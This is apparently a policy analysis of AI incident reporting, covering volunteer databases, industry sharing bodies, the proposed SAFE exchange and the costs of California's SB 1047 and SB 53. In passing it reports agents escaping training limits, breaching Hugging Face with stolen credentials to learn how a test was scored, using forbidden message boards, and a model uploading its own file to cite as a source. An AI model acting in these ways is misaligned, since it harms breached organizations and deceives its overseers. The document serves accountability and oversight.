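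NASA described its record number of reports in 2023 as a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but air traffic was also recovering from the pandemic, and NASA runs the reporting system. Because pilots choose whether to report, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether reporting improved or flying became more dangerous.

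A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. A program for business and charter aviation received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests milder weather and better safety as possible reasons, but acknowledges that people may simply have reported less.

Comparing reports from separate sources is one way to estimate how many incidents go unreported. The wildlife study found that reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the FAA's database and added information to another 7%. The less the reports of two independent groups overlap, the more collisions have probably gone unreported. An AI agency could compare developers' reports with those from victims and cloud providers. In the meantime, legislators should not assume that the developer with the most reports is the most dangerous, since it may only have searched its logs most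 thoroughly.

### Databases built from news reports

The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors review them and group those about the same event. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. A similar collection, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, but it classified harm differently and also included controversies, so researchers could not easily combine the two.

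The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the web for news of AI incidents and classifies them. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 kinds of information that an incident report might contain. Governments can adopt the framework as a template, which would make reports easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to file a report.

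Volunteer-run collections of AI incidents are useful for studying harms that people notice, but they are a poor basis for counting them. Dixon and Frase list thirteen incidents that volunteers added in May and June 2023. In one, the National Eating Disorders Association in the US took down a chatbot that reportedly gave harmful dieting advice. Another covered more than 736 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The press knew about so many crashes largely because carmakers had to report them to NHTSA, so the volunteers depended on a mandatory reporting system.

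Events inside an AI laboratory rarely reach such a database, because a journalist usually needs a victim, a leak, a court filing or a company statement to write about one. Justin Flores, a commenter on Accascina's article, gives the example of an agent at Alibaba that escaped its limits during training. The team first thought it was an ordinary security breach, and traced it to their own agent only by comparing firewall records with training logs. They described the event briefly in a long research paper, and Flores says the press didn't report it for months.

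On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six previously unreported incidents and promised faster public disclosure. In one, a model couldn't find a public source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this case to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes what appears to be the same case and says OpenAI discovered it on May 25, 2026. If the two cases are the same, OpenAI took about seven months to find the incident and another 114 days to publish it.

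Under OpenAI's new framework, researchers report problems to the company's senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate. The company says it will publish some cases before it has fixed the problem, so the public should learn of them sooner. But outsiders still can't tell what its leaders decided not to investigate or publish.

### Companies that report to one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers exchange information before it reaches the press. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer that found a new way around its safeguards could warn its competitors, which might have the same weakness.

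In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished this kind of exchange from incident reporting and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the same month, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. The distinction is fair, but it means that legislators do not learn from the Forum's exchange when something has gone wrong.

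After the Hugging Face breach, another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, run by the nonprofit Linux Foundation, proposed a broader system. It published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

SAFE would require reports of much that California's law leaves out. Members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's systems without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorized. They would also report some near misses. Under the draft, a mistaken belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident but "does not remove the duty to report it", as quoted in Axios' *Tech companies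 propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A member whose agents had attacked Hugging Face would have had to report the attack, even though nobody was hurt.

Members would meet several deadlines:

- They would tell affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if their data may have been exposed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
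- They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate.
- They would describe how they had fixed the problem within 90 days.

They would also preserve the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the near misses to be the most valuable part. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that nobody publishes it when an agent probes a boundary and fails, though other organizations running similar agents need to know.

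SAFE's backers say they modeled it on ASRS, but they have copied only some of what makes ASRS work. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as analyzing "flight accidents", but ASRS's protections exclude accidents. An Nvidia executive compared an agent's records to an aircraft's flight recorder, but flight recorders are for accident investigators, who have legal powers that SAFE would lack. SAFE also has no formal safe harbor, so a report could still expose a company to a lawsuit. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that companies want to share anyway, as they already do with information about hackers. But that information usually concerns someone else's wrongdoing, while a report to SAFE would often describe the company's own.

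Accascina mainly objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since companies would run it and governments could only observe. He would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons unless there was a specific, documented reason to withhold them. The organization involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This would address the strongest reason to distrust an industry-run system, that members might keep quiet about a problem because it embarrassed them.

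SAFE's biggest weakness is its membership. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose agents were involved in the incidents of 2026, do not belong to the alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Hugging Face is a member, so SAFE might receive a report from a victim but not from the developer responsible. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were awaiting approval, and conceded that market pressures would make some of them question whether to share. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so it has no record of results to judge.

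| System | What it collects | Who supplies it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports of AI incidents | The public | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | News reports of AI incidents | Automated web searches | Everyone |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies | Member companies |
| SAFE, as proposed | Incidents and some near misses | Member organizations | SAFE, with some findings public |

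### The case for combining three kinds of reporting

Dixon and Frase argue that no single kind of reporting is enough. They propose a hybrid of *mandatory* reports from organizations, *voluntary* reports from people and groups with no duty to file, and *citizen* reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. A central authority would set minimum standards for all three, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. They also propose an independent board to investigate serious incidents, and automated collection of technical data.

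They draw their argument from other industries. Healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, which left some incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare. In transportation, investigative boards look for root causes and recommend changes. In cybersecurity, the US government started with standards and other soft measures but has since made reporting mandatory in some areas.

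The systems described above support much of this. NHTSA's order gave the public comparable records on named companies, which voluntary databases have not done. ASRS collects reports of small mistakes that few mandates would cover. Dixon and Frase were also right to worry about inconsistent data, since California, the European Union, the federal guidance and SAFE now define a reportable AI incident differently.

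Citizen reporting has found things that companies did not disclose, such as OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which outside researchers documented. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) adds that many risks appear only after people start using a model, and depend on how they use it. Users may therefore encounter problems that no laboratory test anticipated, which is a good reason to listen to them.

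Users seldom report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A public portal will therefore miss most complaints unless the companies that receive them must pass on the serious ones.

Combining the three kinds of reporting would not automatically close the gap in reporting from inside laboratories. When OpenAI's agents used unsanctioned message boards during training, California's mandate did not clearly cover the incident, OpenAI did not report it voluntarily at the time, and no citizen could see it. An engineer could have told the authorities under the proposal's voluntary part, but only if she noticed the problem and was willing to risk her job.

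Dixon and Frase's proposal is therefore sound but incomplete. The mandatory part needs a trigger as clear as NHTSA's, such as an agent's unauthorized entry into another organization's systems. The voluntary part should let individuals report without their employer's consent and protect them when they do. Automated collection could supply the missing totals needed to calculate incident rates, because developers already record what their agents do and could report how many sessions they ran and how many they checked.

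The hybrid should also be easy to use. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. A similar office for AI would give a developer that discovered an intrusion one place to call, even if it did not yet know which agency was responsible. The office could also send Congress a running list of the reports it received, without the technical details that an attacker could use.

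## The cost to developers and to innovation

Reporting takes staff time and creates legal risk. Technology companies have warned since 2024 that California's AI safety rules would hold back innovation, and that warning was central to the debate over SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

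According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction". In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom accepted the need for safeguards. But he objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security and could curtail useful innovation.

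| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required before training | Not required |
| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | No |
| Cloud operators must identify large customers | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes, if they work on critical risks | No |
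| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The innovation argument was strongest against SB 1047's ban on release, because a developer that misjudged the risk could have lost a product or faced a very large fine. Reporting an incident does not stop a company from releasing anything. Yet SB 53 also narrowed the definition of an incident, lengthened the reporting deadline and dropped the protection for contractors, and the cost of shutdown controls and audits cannot justify those changes.

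### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two of them fit the breach well, because OpenAI's agents acted on their own in ways nobody had requested and the controls that should have isolated them failed. The bill's reporting duty also had no exception for tests and did not require an injury.

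It is harder to say whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Hundreds of agents with stolen credentials attacked outside systems for about two days and could have moved on to a more important target. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to learn how their test was scored, and that the breach revealed a danger without increasing it. A court might reject that distinction as too fine, so Wiener is probably right, but the text does not settle the question.

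Under SB 1047, as under SB 53, a report on the breach itself would have told the state little. A report on the misbehavior that began in May would have been more useful, and the state could have received it up to 12 days sooner under SB 1047's deadline than under SB 53's. But it would have been harder to show that agents using a forbidden message board had increased the risk of mass casualties.

SB 1047's fines might not have applied to a late report, because they covered only violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still have asked for a court order. SB 53's maximum fines are much lower, but the law expressly penalizes a large developer for failing to report.

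Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that Mission Local's inquiry ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Her reply defends the governor's overall record but does not address Wiener's claim about the breach.

### What reporting costs a developer

Official figures for developers' costs are scarce. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final vote, estimates the state's costs but not the developers', and the Assembly committee's analysis gives no figure for developers either. The state Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate appears to rest on an earlier version of the bill, under which the Attorney General would have received the incident reports.

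The best available estimate of staff time comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required quarterly reports. It estimated that 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). That is about 333 hours each, or a sixth of one full-time job. CCIA, a technology trade association, still considered quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for one or two a year.

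Those hours cover answering a government survey, and monitoring agents costs far more. OpenAI reports spending more than $500,000 a day to review its agents' actions, which would come to over $180 million in a full year. But OpenAI is working through a large backlog after a breach, and any company that runs autonomous agents has its own reasons to monitor them. SB 53 does not require continuous monitoring, so most of this spending is not a cost of that law. A new duty to check logs promptly would raise costs, mainly for companies that do little checking now.

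Legal review is expensive when lawyers must decide within days whether an event meets a vague definition. Neither California analysis estimates this cost. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained in a joint letter that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a fine. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds that deadlines set on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause can produce unreliable reports.

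SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, because it asks for four basic facts and lets the developer amend its report. A 60-day correction period could extend a 15-day deadline to 75 days or more. Such a period makes sense for filling in a missing field, but a company should not be able to use it to file the whole report late.

Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of *exposing trade secrets and security weaknesses*, because it depends on what leaks and who gets it. The three trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential risk summaries from Cal OES. Those summaries are a more attractive target than incident reports, which need only a short description. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents involving AI agents, suggests replacing narrative with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide who filed them. That would work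 poorly in California, where so few companies report that a category might contain reports from only one.

Plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use reports as evidence. This could cost a developer nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on the harm, and no official estimate covers it. In its complaint against OpenAI, California already compares the number of incidents the company disclosed publicly with the larger number it gave investigators.

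That prospect may deter employees from keeping candid records. An engineer who expects a lawsuit may phone a colleague instead of recording that a safeguard failed, or a manager may route every discussion through lawyers. The official analyses do not estimate this effect, which would be hard to measure because the evidence would be records that were never made. A record-keeping duty can limit the effect. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to keep their safety test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

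Whistleblower protection adds little routine cost. Under SB 1047, a developer could have met its duty to tell staff about their rights by posting workplace notices and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff. The trade groups objected that SB 53 would create special whistleblower rules for a single industry, and that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also argued that existing law was enough, claiming that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report substantial dangers to public health. But that law mainly covers fraud against investors, so it would not provide that protection.

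### The same team at two companies

Suppose a developer hires four people to investigate and report incidents. Each costs $400,000 a year including benefits, and the company spends another $400,000 on outside lawyers and software, for a total of $2 million. The table compares this with the federal estimate of 333 hours, at an assumed $200 an hour.

| | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 million revenue |
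|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only | About $67,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Small reporting team | $2 million | 0.4% | 20% |

The main argument for size thresholds is that a large company would barely notice the expense of a compliance team, while a start-up might have to cut its research staff to pay for one. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a large developer as one with more than $100 million in revenue. A $2 million compliance team would take 2% of revenue at that threshold. The Legislature raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opponents.

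Even so, the 20% figure exaggerates the burden on a start-up that trains a frontier model. Few companies with $10 million in revenue could pay for that much computing without investors. If this one raised $100 million and spent it on training, the reporting team would cost 2% of that amount. Most start-ups use far fewer than 10^26 operations in training and owe California no incident reports.

A law that applies only above a threshold gives the state no information about developers below it. The trade groups made this point against SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with an influential model. Newsom's expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. It also noted that a revenue test could cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The trade groups overstated the problem, however, because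 SB 53's duty to report incidents does not depend on revenue.

Computing power is an imperfect measure too, as Matias and Zhang argued about New York's law. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, proposes performance thresholds instead in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) and warns that computing thresholds burden open-source projects. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether a performance threshold applied, and testing could cost a small company more than filing a report. The EU uses computing power as a starting point but lets regulators also consider a model's capabilities and number of users.

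A legislature can set different thresholds for different duties. Frameworks, audits and regular summaries cost money every year, so it makes sense to require them only from companies that can afford them. Incident notices cost little unless something goes wrong. If an AI agent from a start-up with $10 million in revenue broke into a hospital's computers, and the notice took 40 hours at $200 an hour, it would cost $8,000, or 0.08% of revenue. Requiring this notice from every company would leave far fewer incidents unreported without making every start-up hire a reporting team.

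### What a safe harbor should protect

Without a safe harbor, a company that reports incidents may end up worse off than one that keeps quiet. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

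In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and causes $5 million in losses. If the developer reported the incident, the report would show that a manager had ignored an alert. The state can fine the developer $2 million for poor security, plus $1 million if it hides the incident. If the developer stays silent, it has a 30% chance of being found out and having to pay for the losses and both fines, $8 million in total, so the expected cost of silence is $2.4 million.

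In this example, a candid report would prove both the hospital's case and the state's if it could be used in court. If reports were barred from court, each would have to rely on other evidence and would have a 50% chance of winning. Reduced penalties would mean halving the security fine.

| Protection for a company that reports | Expected cost of reporting | What happens to the hospital's claim |
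|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | It can use the report and recover its losses |
| Reduced penalties | $6 million | It can use the report and recover its losses |
| Bar on using the report in court | $3.5 million | It can sue, but needs other evidence |
| Full immunity | $0 | It recovers nothing |

A company that considered only money would not report unless it had full immunity. The hospital would then pay for the developer's mistake, and a reckless company could escape liability by reporting first. Reduced penalties keep the company accountable but hardly affect its decision, because the lawsuit costs much more than the fine.

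Whistleblower protection changes this calculation. If it made enough employees feel safe speaking up to raise the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected cost of silence would be $4.8 million. Reporting would then be cheaper than silence under the bar on court use, even though the hospital could still sue. Protecting employees therefore reduces how much immunity lawmakers have to offer developers for reporting.

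Barring the use of incident reports in court is therefore the best starting point for incidents that harm someone, as long as the company's original logs and messages remain available to courts. Lawmakers can give companies more protection for near misses, because no victim would lose compensation. They should withdraw the protection from a company that files a false report or destroys evidence. Legislators can still see the reports under these rules, since they are not seeking damages.

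Aviation shows that a mandatory system can also be lenient toward people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and follow a "just culture", which spares people punishment for honest mistakes. But that protection is designed mainly for the people who report, so it is a better model for protecting an engineer who admits leaving a test connected to the internet than for limiting what her company owes a hospital.

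### One national rule or several state rules

Developers often object to complying with different rules in each state. For incident reports, the differences are currently small, because New York adopted California's definition of an incident. New York dropped its earlier definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes as tied to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could prepare one report within New York's 72-hour deadline and send it to both states.

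The burden will grow if California widens its definition in 2027 and New York does not. Lawyers would then have to judge some events under two tests. A company could avoid much of that work by using the broader definition everywhere, though it would then report more to New York than the law requires. Conflicting audit standards would be harder to reconcile, since one audit might not satisfy both states.

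A single federal system would spare companies this work, and a national agency could compare incidents from every developer. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said federal regulation was the better way. But two years after the veto, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, so opposing state rules had meant relying largely on companies' promises.

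The FRONTIER Act would override state law in only three areas, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as narrower than the blanket approach of an earlier proposal. But incident reporting is one of the three, so the narrower scope hardly helps states with the exchange of information. California also has an interest in uniformity, and SB 53 overrides city and county rules on frontier models.

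California and New York can both accept a federal report in place of a state one, which is a better compromise than preemption. The Assembly committee thought California's version might become the basis for a national system. California should also adopt New York's rule that developers send the state a copy of each federal report, so that it keeps its access to the information. Sending a copy takes minutes, so preemption would save developers hardly any more work, and the states would lose the information.

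### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. In its letter, it wrote that a federal law would be ideal but that AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington". It argued that the bill would formalize practices it and several rivals already followed, and that without such a law, competition might tempt developers to disclose less. Anthropic has a commercial interest in binding its rivals to the same rules, but its support is still evidence that the law would not seriously slow its work, because a company has little reason to support a law that would.

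The main organized opposition to SB 53 came from trade associations. The Assembly committee's list of registered opponents does not include OpenAI, though the company may have objected to the bill in other ways. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill before the state that year was SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders did oppose.

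On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that evade a developer's internal controls.

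This would cover the Hugging Face breach and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. It would not cover the false tip to Philadelphia police or the visa applications, because Anthropic's models used public forms and did not have to break through any security. The request that Engadget quotes concerns monitoring and does not mention a duty for developers to report what they find. Lawmakers would have to add that duty to get more information from the change.

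### Has reporting slowed AI development?

The opponents quoted in California's two official analyses predicted harm to innovation but did not cite a study that measured it. The Chamber of Progress, for example, warned in a letter that SB 53 could push AI development out of the state or abroad. In the same letter, it objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final bill did not contain. Moving out of California would do little to help a developer that still offered its models in New York, where the RAISE Act will apply.

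SB 53's first year cannot show whether the law burdens developers or slows innovation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. If companies have filed few reports, steady progress in AI shows only that a rarely used reporting duty did not slow them. OpenAI's request for a stricter law is somewhat better evidence that developers can tolerate the current one, although the company made the request under heavy public pressure.

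The effect of California's law on innovation would be hard to measure convincingly because so few companies train frontier models, and their progress also depends on chips, investment and competition. Researchers could check whether developers stop training just below 10^26 operations, which would suggest that they are avoiding the law, but most developers keep the necessary computing figures private. California could learn about the burden more easily by asking each developer how many hours it spent on reporting and how many releases it delayed as a result. The Department of Technology must already review the law's thresholds every year, so it could collect the answers for the Legislature.
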